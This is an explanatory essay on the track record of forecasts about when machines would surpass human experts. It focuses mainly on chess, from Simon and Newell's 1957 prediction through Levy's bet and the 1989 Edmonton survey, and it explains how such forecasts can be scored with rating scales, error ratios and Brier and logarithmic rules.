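# Forecasting when machines surpass human experts: the record in chess, Go, protein structure and mathematics

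## Deciding what counts as machine superiority and how to score a forecast

Since the 1950s, people have predicted when machines would outperform human experts. Enough has now happened in chess, Go, protein structure prediction and mathematics to check those predictions, and to ask whether the data available at the time would have supported better ones. The comparison depends on which event counts as machine superiority and how to measure a forecast's error. In chess, the choice of event alone can change the date by nine years.

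Chess is a two-player game on 64 squares, with no hidden pieces and no element of chance. Programs have played complete games since about 1957, and decades of tournament ratings make chess the best measured of the four fields. Go began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Go has so many more possible games than chess that programs stayed at amateur level until 2015.

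A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Researchers find the shape in the laboratory by X-ray crystallography and similar methods, which can take years, while a prediction program predicts it from the amino acid sequence. In mathematics, the task is to produce a proof. Machines have worked on contest problems, whose answers the organisers already know, and on unsolved problems.

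Two groups made most of the forecasts: domain experts (chess grandmasters, Go professionals, structural biologists and mathematicians) and AI practitioners, who build or study the machines. Some forecasters belonged to both groups.

### The event that settles a forecast

A forecast from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) asks whether a machine that could beat people at chess but do nothing else would count. The forecast is too vague to tell. A checkable forecast needs a resolution event, which is an observable result that settles whether the forecast was right.

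For chess, the usual date for machine superiority is May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ over six games. If Deep Blue had lost one of the games it won, Kasparov would have won the match by the same score. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, points out in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that the match win does not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall, and dates superiority to 2006 instead. That year, the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, and the highest rating any person had reached was Kasparov's 2851.

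The later date also rests on weak evidence. Programs on the Swedish list earn their ratings mainly against other programs, and the computer scientist Kenneth Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that such games do not connect to the human rating system. A 51-point lead across two separate pools therefore shows little. The matches of the period, which Regan lists, are better evidence. Deep Fritz drew 4–4 with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002, and two other programs drew with Kasparov in 2003. Hydra then beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½ in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, by then world champion, 4–2 in 2006. Most of these machines ran on ordinary computers, unlike Deep Blue, so they were not simply its successors. A machine first won the match in 1997, but the outcome remained in doubt until roughly 2005–2006.

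One could argue for an earlier date based on the quality of the moves. Regan rates players by comparing their moves with the choices of a strong later program. By that measure, Deep Blue played at 2915 and Kasparov at 2610 in their first match, in 1996, though Kasparov won it 4–2. The error bars are around 200 points either way, and Regan warns that the method actually measures similarity to the judging program, which is a reason not to base a date on it.

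Go offers three candidates within twenty months, all matches won by AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional at the second-lowest of nine grades, 5–0. No program had beaten a professional in even games on the full board before. DeepMind held the match in private, and Silver and Hassabis (2016) did not announce the result until 27 January 2016, in *AlphaGo*, so anyone who made a Go forecast in between was predicting something that had already happened. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, for a decade one of the world's leading players, 4–1. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world number one, 3–0.

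Short matches leave room for luck here too. Of two equal players, a given one will win at least four games out of five about 19 per cent of the time. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, addresses this by using a later result. In October 2017 DeepMind announced a new version that had won 89 games out of 100 against the version that played Ke Jie. Grace reasons that if the older version could win more than 11 per cent of its games against Ke Jie, the new one should win more than half. This assumes that strength adds up along a single scale, which is only roughly true. But a player with an 11 per cent chance in each game would win three in a row only about once in 750 attempts, so 2017 looks like a safe date for machine superiority. Further matches will not refine that date, because Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, announced that AlphaGo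 would stop playing them.

Protein structure predictions are scored against structures measured in the laboratory, not against a human champion. Because the measured structure defines a perfect score, no program can outscore it. Superiority therefore has to mean something weaker, namely that predictions differ from the measured structure by only about the size of experimental error. The usual date is late 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached that level in the field's blind test.

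In mathematics, a forecast can be about any of several events of increasing difficulty. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The contestants are secondary-school students, and the rules aim to give gold to about one in twelve, so this score puts a machine level with very good teenagers. The harder events are solving research-level test problems with known answers, then minor open problems, then famous ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, picked the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody would know how to estimate. Even a machine that proved a famous conjecture no mathematician could prove would have surpassed them on only one problem, and it could still be worse at other parts of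 the job, such as choosing which questions are worth asking.

| Field | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Blue wins a game against Kasparov but loses the match 2–4 | February 1996 |
| Chess | Deep Blue beats Kasparov 3½–2½ | May 1997 |
| Chess | Top machine rating (2902) passes the top human rating (2851) | 2006 |
| Go | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui 5–0 | October 2015, public in January 2016 |
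| Go | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | March 2016 |
| Go | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie 3–0 | May 2017 |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2 comes close to experimental accuracy in the blind test | November 2020 |
| Mathematics | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 |

The fair rule is to score each forecast against the event its author named. A forecast that "a program will beat the world chess champion" came true in 1997. If the forecast was instead that "programs will play chess better than any human", the date could be 1997 or 2006, so it should get a separate score for each year.

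### Ratings, stones and distances

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale. A master stands at about 2200 and a grandmaster at 2500 or more, and only a handful of people have ever passed 2800. Only differences carry meaning. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

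For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76, so the player should take about 76 points from 100 games. The table in the International Chess Federation's regulations (FIDE, 2023) gives the same figure for gaps of 198 to 206 points.

By the formula, Rybka's lead of 51 points over Kasparov's peak corresponds to an expected score of 0.57 per game, or 3.4 points from six games. Deep Blue scored 3.5 from six in 1997. The machine's lead was about the same in 1997 and 2006, so the argument for 2006 has to rest on the amount of evidence behind it.

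After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. A favourite with a 200-point lead gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat. A reliable estimate needs many games, and machines seldom played many against people. Regan counts at most a dozen such games, under standard conditions, for any major version of a machine. FIDE's current rules also exclude matches in which one player has no rating. At the top of the scale, ratings stop being useful for comparing machines with people. The best program of July 2020 had a rating of 3558, according to AI Impacts, against a human record of 2882. Taken at face value, that 676-point gap means the human would score about two points in a hundred games.

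Go players are ranked from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 7 dan for the strongest amateurs. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan. Players measure differences in strength in stones, the extra pieces that the weaker player may put on the board before the game starts. One amateur rank is worth roughly one stone. Professional ranks are much closer together, with perhaps two or three stones between the bottom and the top. Programmers adopted the same unit, and Silver and Hassabis reported that AlphaGo beat the other leading programs even after giving them four free moves.

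The European Go Federation, or EGF, turns ranks into numbers. An amateur rank is worth 100 points and a professional rank 30, with 1 dan amateur at 2100, 1 dan professional at 2700 and 9 dan professional at 2940. These look like Elo ratings but behave differently. In the EGF's formula the chance that a player rated r₁ beats one rated r₂ comes to

1 / (1 + ((3300 − r₁)/(3300 − r₂))⁷).

A 20-kyu player has a 44 per cent chance of beating someone one rank higher. A 6-dan amateur has only a 25 per cent chance against a 7-dan, although the rating gap is the same 100 points, because strong players make fewer of the blunders that let a weaker opponent recover. The formula gives a 2-dan professional, Fan Hui's rank, about a 4 per cent chance against a 9-dan professional, Lee Sedol's rank. The professional part of the scale is provisional and 9-dan players vary a good deal in strength, but this gap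 explains why many people who accepted the Fan Hui result could still doubt that AlphaGo would beat Lee five months later.

The main scale for proteins is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score). It comes from CASP, a blind test held every two years since 1994, in which organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have solved but not yet published. A computer lays the predicted chain over the measured one and finds the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its true position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so 62, 85, 97 and 100 per cent give a score of 86. Above about 90, a prediction is close to experimental accuracy. The score takes only one atom per amino acid, so a high value does not guarantee that the side chains, which matter for designing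 drugs, are in the right place.

### From a forecast to a score

The simplest measure is the signed error, which is the forecast year minus the actual year. If someone predicted in 1990 that a program would beat the world chess champion in 2000, the error is +3 years, because it happened in 1997. A positive error means the machine succeeded sooner than forecast. If the same forecast is scored against 2006, the error is −6 years, and the forecast counts as too optimistic about machines instead of too pessimistic.

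An error measured only in years treats long and short forecasts alike. A forecast made in 1960 for 2000 also has an error of +3, but it was far more impressive than the one made in 1990. Dividing the forecast interval (from the forecast to the predicted year) by the lead time (from the forecast to the event) accounts for this difference. The ratio is 10/7, or 1.43, for the 1990 forecast and 40/37, or 1.08, for the 1960 one. A ratio above 1, like a positive error, means that the machine succeeded earlier than predicted.

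The ratio can mislead when the true interval is short. A forecast made in 1996 for 2006 was nine years out, but its ratio is 10 because the true interval was only one year. It is best to report both the error in years and the ratio. Anyone averaging ratios should also use the geometric mean. If one forecast is twice the true interval and another is half of it, the arithmetic mean of their ratios is 1.25, which falsely suggests a bias toward late dates.

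To measure a forecast's error in years, someone must first convert its wording into a single year. Armstrong and Sotala did this for 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Armstrong took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, and the median prediction from a group, and made a judgement call on phrases like "within thirty years". These choices can change the score. Suppose a chess forecast made in 1990 said "within twenty years". Treated as a point forecast for 2010, it has an error of +13 years against the 1997 match. Treated as a range with its midpoint in 2000, it has an error of +3 years. Read literally, as a deadline, it was right. "Not before 2000" is a lower bound, which the 1997 match proved false. Deadlines and bounds are better marked true or false than given an error in years.

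Probabilities allow a finer score. For a yes-or-no question the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better in both. Imagine that the 1990 forecaster had given a 20 per cent chance of a machine win by the end of 1995, 50 per cent by 2000 and 75 per cent by 2005. With the event in 1997 the outcomes are no, yes and yes. The Brier scores are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.06, an average of 0.12, and the logarithmic scores average 0.40. Answering 50 per cent every time would have earned 0.25 and 0.69. (These are not three independent tests, since one event settles them all.)

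The Brier and logarithmic rules treat extreme confidence differently. Someone who gave the 1997 result one chance in a hundred gets a Brier score of 0.980, and someone who gave it one in a thousand gets 0.998, which is almost the same. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of zero would score infinity. Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who believes the chance is q and states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

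A good score on an easy question doesn't show skill, so Muehlhauser suggests comparing the forecaster with a naive method, such as extending the existing trend in a straight line. For most old forecasts, nobody set up such a comparison at the time. Where the data survive, it can be done afterwards with a back-test, which applies the naive method only to data available when the forecast was made.

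### Quotations, memories and missing probabilities

Muehlhauser found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting works rely on anecdotes. Supporters list forecasts that look prescient, and skeptics list failures. The best-known AI predictions have reached us mostly through the skeptics' lists, and quotations that survive because they were wrong don't show what forecasters in general believed.

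Some famous forecasts may also have been misquoted. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI predictions to their original sources, found that Minsky had denied the quotation soon after it appeared and later said it was made up. The *Life* article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, so it is hard to say what would have proved his forecast wrong.

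A forecast recalled after enthusiasm for the field has faded is weaker evidence than a dated, published one. Minsky later recalled sharing the view of a colleague, John McCarthy, that an intelligent machine was "four to four hundred years" away. That may well have been his opinion in 1970, but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, eleven years after the *Life* article.

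Missing forecasts also distort the record. Most early AI papers gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to publish one than optimists did. Modern collections are skewed too: about 70 per cent of one set of 65 forecasts of human-level AI came from three circles of people, partly because the compilers moved in the same networks. Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding should be treated with caution because it rests on an earlier collection of this kind. They found that 21 of 62 forecasts by people with relevant expertise, and 13 of 33 by others, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. These similar proportions suggest that the experts reasoned much like everyone else, and the data show that they disagreed with one another. The data cannot show who was closest, because most of the forecast dates had not yet arrived in 2012.

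The word "beat" needs particular care because it can cover a win in a single game or with a handicap. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in one game in February 1996, and the Go program Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a top-grade professional, in 2012 with a head start of four or five stones. A prediction that a computer would "beat a master" may therefore have come true years before the event the forecaster meant, and only the original wording can settle which event counts.

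Finally, hardly anyone gave probabilities. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50, and 42 per cent said longer. The survey apparently did not ask how sure anyone was, so these figures are shares of respondents rather than probabilities, and a Brier score computed from them would measure the spread of opinion in the group. Newer forecasts are better in this respect. Open Philanthropy (2023) checked probability forecasts about AI that it had commissioned in 2019 from the forecasting platform Metaculus, and 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Their horizons ran from six months to a little over six years, while people had tried to predict the defeat of a chess champion decades ahead.

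## Chess: what players and programmers predicted

The best-known chess forecast came from two AI practitioners, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. In a 1957 talk, published in 1958, they predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, counted 39 years from the paper to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. If the ten years began with the talk, the deadline was 1967, 30 years before that win.

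The prediction made an exception in case the rules barred machines from competing. The International Chess Federation never let a machine compete for the title, so on a literal reading the prediction cannot have failed. Simon still said later that he had been off by a factor of four, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. That encyclopedia entry misstates the forecast as one about beating "a grand master", who is a much easier opponent than the champion. By that version, Simon would have been wrong by a factor of three, because a machine first beat a leading grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, 31 years after the talk.

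### Early claims and doubts

Chess machines had enthusiasts before Simon and Newell. Winter's *Chess and Computers*, which collects many old statements about chess machines with their original sources, includes one from January 1952. Richard Sprague, a designer at the Computer Research Corporation in California, claimed that the company's new 500-pound computer could play unbeatable chess. Donald Jacobs, who ran a rival firm, offered to bet $1,000 that he could beat it over 20 games. The company declined, saying the defence effort needed the machine too urgently.

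Strong players were more doubtful. In 1963 three Soviet grandmasters discussed on Moscow television whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. Yuri Averbakh expected machines to compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years, around 1998, which was ten years too late. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, compared chess with music and said a machine could never play better than a person. In 2004, after a computer had found one mistake after another in a game he was proud of, he said that it "can outdo anyone now". David Bronstein avoided the question of which would be stronger and predicted separate championships for people and machines by 2000. He was right, as the first world computer championship took place in 1974.

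Also in 1963, the American chess writers I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg thought people would probably keep the title "for centuries to come", unless someone built "a fantastic superspeed electronic brain". Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, fits that description. Because of this condition, the forecast was not simply wrong, but it was nearly useless in 1963 because readers needed to know how likely such a machine was.

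In the August 1968 issue of *Boys' Life*, four years before he became world champion, Bobby Fischer wrote that he had never played a computer but thought one could eventually become champion, since this could hardly be as difficult as putting a man on the moon. He hoped it would not happen in his lifetime, but it happened before he died in 2008. Fischer predicted the outcome correctly but gave no year, so the error in his timing can't be calculated.

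### Levy's bet

The same month, a forecast about chess was backed with money for the first time since Jacobs's offer. David Levy was the Scottish chess champion and worked in the computer science department at Glasgow University. He later became an international master, the rank below grandmaster, and ran a company that wrote chess programs. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalled beating John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, in a casual game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who had recently won easily against a program written by some of McCarthy's associates, thought this was nonsense and offered to bet £500, more than half his annual salary. The host, Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh University, took half of the bet. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn,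 1982) gives the same stakes.

Other AI practitioners joined the bet later. Seymour Papert of MIT put £250 on ten years and told Levy he would have bet on five. Ed Kozdrowicki, a co-author of the chess program COKO, added £250. In about 1974 Michie raised his share to £500 and made a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped to develop. Levy now stood to lose £1,250.

These bets are the closest thing to a stated probability in the early record. Someone who accepts an even bet, and cares about the money, should think their side has at least a 50 per cent chance of winning. McCarthy, Michie, Papert and Kozdrowicki therefore each gave a program at least an even chance of beating Levy by August 1978. No program did, so their forecasts have Brier scores of 0.25 or worse.

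Levy's confidence grew at first. In about 1973 he wrote that no program would earn the international master title before the end of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1979 he had changed his mind. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reprints an interview from that year in which he called it certain that a computer would become champion. Levy traced the change to a 1974 tournament in Stockholm, where a program gave up a piece for a lasting positional advantage just after he had told the audience it wouldn't. But his main argument was that computers would become 100,000 to a million times faster within a decade, and would then overwhelm the best players by calculation alone. He was right that speed would decide the contest, but chess programs sped up far less than he expected. The best ones examined about 4,000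 positions a second in the late 1970s and about 700,000 in 1988, a factor of 175.

In Toronto in 1978, he played Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, in the match that settled the bet. He planned to avoid tactics and make slow moves whose purpose lay further ahead than the program could search. He nearly lost the first game but drew it, then won the next two. In the fourth he tried a sharp, risky opening to see what would happen, and lost. He returned to slow moves in the fifth and won the match 3½–1½.

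McCarthy lost only because the bet was about a match. He would have won if a single serious game had counted, and earlier still if fast games had counted, since Winter records that Chess 4.6 beat Levy at blitz in 1977. Kozdrowicki never paid, but McCarthy did, and wrote that he did not mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, and was sorry that the progress had come from programs that simply examined enormous numbers of positions.

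Levy had told a reporter in 1977 that he would need odds to make such a bet again. Two years later he bet the computer scientist Dan McCracken $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match for another five years, and in 1984 he won that bet too, by beating the program Cray Blitz. He lost a match in December 1989, 21 years after McCarthy had expected it to happen within ten. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat him 4–0, a score he said he had predicted.

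### From the tournament hall to the champion

The best-known guesses of the early 1980s come from the North American Computer Chess Championship, where programmers met every year. Monroe Newborn, a programmer at McGill University, helped to start the event and attended regularly. Sports Illustrated's *Lets go big beige machine* (1977) quotes him as saying that the best players used to come to laugh, now came to watch, and in seven years would "come to learn". It is unclear when that came true. By 1990 the grandmaster Kevin Spraggett had used Deep Thought to prepare for a world championship qualifying match, with no obvious effect on the result.

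At a later championship, Newborn predicted that a program could become world champion within five years. Michael Valvo, an international master and the tournament director, said ten. Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote the home-computer program Sargon, said fifteen. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, whose machine Belle was among the strongest of the time, said more than twenty. Others said it would never happen. The most common prediction was around 2000.

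These guesses are usually dated 1982 but were probably made in 1981. The press report of them appeared in January 1982, the Chessprogramming wiki lists Valvo as tournament director in Los Angeles in November 1981, and the next championship was not until October 1982. The Spracklens' guess of fifteen years was one year short of Deep Blue's 1997 win if counted from 1981, and exactly right if counted from 1982. Thompson, a leading expert on chess machines, was too pessimistic about them, since Deep Blue won less than sixteen years later. He would have been right if he had meant the rating crossover of 2006, but he was talking about a world champion.

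In *The intelligent gamer*, Levy (1984) predicted that a program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game by November 1994. At a press conference in Paris in January 1988, Kasparov was asked whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. He said "No way" and offered his advice to any grandmaster who had trouble with computers.

Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a Danish grandmaster who had once been a contender for the world title. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, who built Deep Thought as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, report in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990) that it also won five other games in the tournament, drew one, lost one and tied for first place. Kasparov had ruled out a win like the one over Larsen for twelve years, and Levy's deadline for it was still six years away. Levy was a much weaker player than Kasparov, but he had been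 attending computer tournaments since 1971 and had seen the programs improve.

Even after Larsen's defeat, Kasparov called the idea of a computer champion ridiculous in a 1989 French interview and said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He argued that no program would match human intuition and imagination. He asked whether a machine could write a novel or conduct the interview, but did not explain why winning at chess would require either ability.

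Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who had built the chess machine Hitech, predicted that a successor to Deep Thought would be stronger than Kasparov within three years. Rocks reports the prediction in *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, a newspaper column of February 1989, and names Berliner as the head of the Deep Thought project. The column must be wrong about his role, because Hsu and colleagues write that the faculty members working on computer chess had no connection with their team. Berliner was five years early if the 1997 match settles the question. But his claim was about strength, and measured against the 2006 crossover he was fourteen years early.

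Most of the Deep Thought team had moved to IBM by October 1990, when Hsu and colleagues announced their next machine. They expected it to search about a billion positions a second, over a thousand times as many as Deep Thought, and to play its first game in 1992. They thought this speed would let it seriously challenge Kasparov, and that with other improvements it would beat him, "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov replied in a private message that such a machine might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He argued that the very best players could prepare for a machine and exploit its particular weaknesses.

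The team was too optimistic about its own schedule. The first match against Kasparov took place in 1996, and the machine that won in 1997 ran at about a fifth of the planned speed. In that sense the team had overestimated the speed it needed, although it had also added a great deal of chess knowledge by then. Kasparov's argument held in 1996, when he lost the first game, then adapted and won the match. But he had assumed that only the human side would get better at exploiting the other's weaknesses, and the IBM team also prepared for the rematch. Levy thought that the second game of 1997, in which Deep Blue outplayed Kasparov in a slow strategic position, was the product of thorough work on that particular opening.

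### The Edmonton survey

The largest set of predictions comes from the world computer championship in Edmonton, Canada, in May 1989, where 43 computer scientists and strong players predicted when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Levy and Newborn published the answers in their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion among chess enthusiasts and programmers, summarizes them. Excluding answers of "never", the mean was 2005 and the median seemed to be about 2000.

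The median is a better summary of what the group believed than the mean. A single answer of 2100 in place of 2000 would raise the mean of 42 answers by more than two years and leave the median unchanged. An answer of "never" cannot be included in a mean, but it can count toward a median as a very late date. The group's median prediction was three years late, and its mean was eight years late.

The summary names five respondents. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Thought's chips, said 1994. Larry Kaufman, a strong player who also worked on chess programs, said 1995. Robert Hyatt, the main author of Cray Blitz, said 2000. Levy said 2014, and David Cahlander said never. Hsu and Kaufman were both closer to 1997 than the group's mean, and Hsu had the advantage of working on the machine in question. But five of the 43 answers are too few to show whether programmers as a group did better than players,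 and the summary does not report the two groups separately.

The wording could also refer to either a single game or a match, as people in the 1993 discussion noticed at once. Don Wedding guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Roy Eassa guessed 1993 and 2003. Paul Rubin guessed 1996 for a game and never for a match, because no champion would agree to play one after losing a game to a machine that kept getting stronger. Kasparov lost his first regulation game to a computer in February 1996, as Maclean's (1996) reported, so Wedding and Rubin had the right year for the game. Wedding's guess for the match was 23 years too late. Hyatt, who had answered the survey, said that he and the other respondents had understood it to mean a match.

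Four years before the event, predictions in the discussion still varied widely. Matthew Phelps expected a machine to play at world championship level in early 1994. Paul Hsieh said about 1996, which was nearly right, but he was also willing to bet that the winner would be a commercial program and not Deep Blue. Abhay Thorat said 2008. Steven Edwards, who worked at a computer company, had won a $50 bet that a program would reach a rating of 2400 by the end of 1990. He then went double or nothing on a machine becoming world champion, by rating or by match, before the end of 1995, a deadline that turned out to be less than a year and a half too early.

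Since the survey, Hyatt had changed his prediction for the defeat to between 2010 and 2020, because of the trouble his program, Cray Blitz, had with isolated passed pawns. An isolated passed pawn has no enemy pawn able to stop it and no friendly pawn beside it to protect it. It may reach the end of the board and win the game, or the other side may surround and capture it. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but Cray Blitz could not, because the outcome lay too many moves ahead to calculate. In a tournament two weeks earlier, the program had created such a pawn from a solid position, tied up its pieces defending it, and been lucky to draw. Hyatt described another program that kept a rook on a normally strong row with nothing there to attack. He thought following general rules like these would be good enough against masters, but not against Kasparov.

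Hyatt had spent years on the problem and argued carefully, but his argument made his forecast much worse. His error went from +3 years to +18, taking the midpoint of his range. Programs did judge these positions badly, as he said, but they didn't have to overcome this weakness before one could win. In 1989 Winter had raised the possibility that programs would calculate so well that their poor planning hardly mattered, and something close to this happened. After the 1997 match, Levy still thought Kasparov understood far more about chess than Deep Blue did.

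Other programmers became more pessimistic too. In a book from the Edmonton championship, Tony Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta, who both wrote chess programs, said that it might take "a few years" to defeat Kasparov. Thompson (1990), in *ComputerChess History*, agreed in his preface that the goal was in sight, which was very different from his answer in 1981. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) includes several views from a conference panel a year later. Marsland expected the champion to lose an informal game within ten years and a twelve-game match within 25. Schaeffer thought that the usual methods would not beat the champion in a match "for a long time to come". He wrote that it was still easy to find positions that a program did not understand, and that making the program a thousand times faster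 would not help. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match six years later, running about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought had in 1990.

### What Levy predicted in 1986

Levy's answer of 2014 is surprising because he had already published a much better forecast. In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, Levy (1986) plotted how well programs had performed against people over the years and extended the trend with a straight line. There are two versions of the date he got.

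Levy gave the predicted date as 1997 in the 2005 interview for the museum's oral history, where he said his line had turned out "spot on", and he repeated it in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* in 2016. Jay Whitley took a different date, 1994, from the graph in Levy and Newborn's book and posted it in the Phelps and Whitley discussion in March 1993.

Whitley's version deserves more weight. He wrote four years before the match, so he could not have adjusted the date to fit the result, and he had the book's account of the graph to go by. Levy was speaking two decades after his article, and in the same interview he dated his own defeat by Deep Thought to 1991 before correcting it to 1989. The two dates may still be compatible. Programs were gaining roughly 40 rating points a year, so someone could get either date from the same line by changing the world champion's assumed rating by about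 120 points. Without that explanation, 1994 is the documented forecast, with an error of −3 years after a lead time of eleven years, and 1997 is only Levy's later recollection.

Both dates are far more accurate than the one Levy gave in Edmonton in 1989. A published trend already pointed to the mid-1990s, but he chose a date about twenty years later. He seems not to have trusted the trend in 1997 either, since before the rematch he did not believe that IBM could improve Deep Blue enough in fifteen months. He explained afterwards that he had spent years listening to people predict progress faster than it came. That experience had won him two bets, but it was misleading him by the late 1980s.

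*The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess* (Levy, 1997), written after the match, reviewed two decades of predictions to see who had been nearly right and how far off they were. It compared them with two extrapolations, one based on positions searched per second and one on the yearly gain in playing strength. Levy also concluded that Deep Blue was clearly among the top four players in the world, along with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, but he did not rank it above them.

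### Players and programmers compared

Unless a row in the table below names another event, the forecast is about a machine beating the world champion or becoming world champion, and the table compares it with May 1997. For a missed deadline, the error is the time from the deadline to the event. The ratio is the forecast interval divided by the lead time.

| Made | Forecaster | Group | Forecast | Error (years) | Ratio |
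|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Programmers | By 1967 | −30 | 0.25 |
| 1963 | Averbakh | Player | Competes with grandmasters, about 1998 | +10 | 1.40 |
| 1968 | McCarthy and Michie | Programmers | Beats Levy by 1978 | −11 | 0.48 |
| 1981 | Newborn | Programmer | By 1986 | −11 | 0.31 |
| 1981 | Valvo | Player | 1991 | −6 | 0.63 |
| 1981 | Dan and Kathe Spracklen | Programmers | 1996 | −1 | 0.94 |
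| 1981 | Most common view | Mixed | About 2000 | +3 | 1.19 |
| 1981 | Thompson | Programmer | After 2001 | At least +4 | Over 1.25 |
| 1984 | Levy | Both | Beats a grandmaster by 1994 | True | – |
| 1986 | Levy's trend line | Both | 1994 | −3 | 0.73 |
| 1988 | Kasparov | Player | No win over a grandmaster before 2000 | At least +12 | Over 14 |
| 1989 | Berliner | Both | By 1992 | −5 | 0.38 |
| 1989 | Hsu | Programmer | 1994 | −3 | 0.63 |
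| 1989 | Kaufman | Both | 1995 | −2 | 0.75 |
| 1989 | Hyatt | Programmer | 2000 | +3 | 1.38 |
| 1989 | Levy | Both | 2014 | +17 | 3.13 |
| 1989 | Edmonton median | Mixed | About 2000 | +3 | 1.38 |
| 1989 | Edmonton mean | Mixed | 2005 | +8 | 2.00 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought team | Programmers | Perhaps as soon as 1992 | −5 | 0.29 |
| 1991 | Marsland | Programmer | By 2016 | True | – |
| 1993 | Hyatt | Programmer | 2010–2020 | +18 | 5.50 |

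In his 1989 column, Rocks wrote that programmers' predictions had been wildly optimistic, and that every chess writer who said "never" had eventually regretted it. This is about right for the period up to then. Most programmers who gave a date chose one that was too early. Players tended to give no date, or to say that machines could not surpass human experts. Valvo is the only player in the table who predicted too early a date. The pattern does not hold after 1989, because Hyatt and Schaeffer, both programmers, became nearly as doubtful as Kasparov.

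The very early and very late forecasts often assumed that a machine would need something like human understanding to beat the best players. McCarthy thought programmers would supply it within ten years. Smyslov and Kasparov thought nobody ever would, and Hyatt thought it would take until at least 2010. The better forecasts mostly came from people who considered computing speed. Levy's trend line tracked the results of faster machines, whether or not they understood anything. Hsu was designing the chips. The Spracklens, whose 1981 forecast was the closest of all, attributed about 90 per cent of the recent improvement in programs at the time to speed. Berliner and the Deep Thought team found that counting on speed was not enough by itself, because someone still had to finish building the machine.

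Later forecasts were not reliably more accurate. The most common prediction in 1981, almost sixteen years before the event, was off by three years, while Hyatt's, made only four years before, was off by eighteen. The forecasts that landed within three years of 1997 should not be ranked against each other, because a different result in one game of the 1997 match could have delayed the event by several years. The Edmonton median would then have looked more accurate than Hsu's or Kaufman's forecast.

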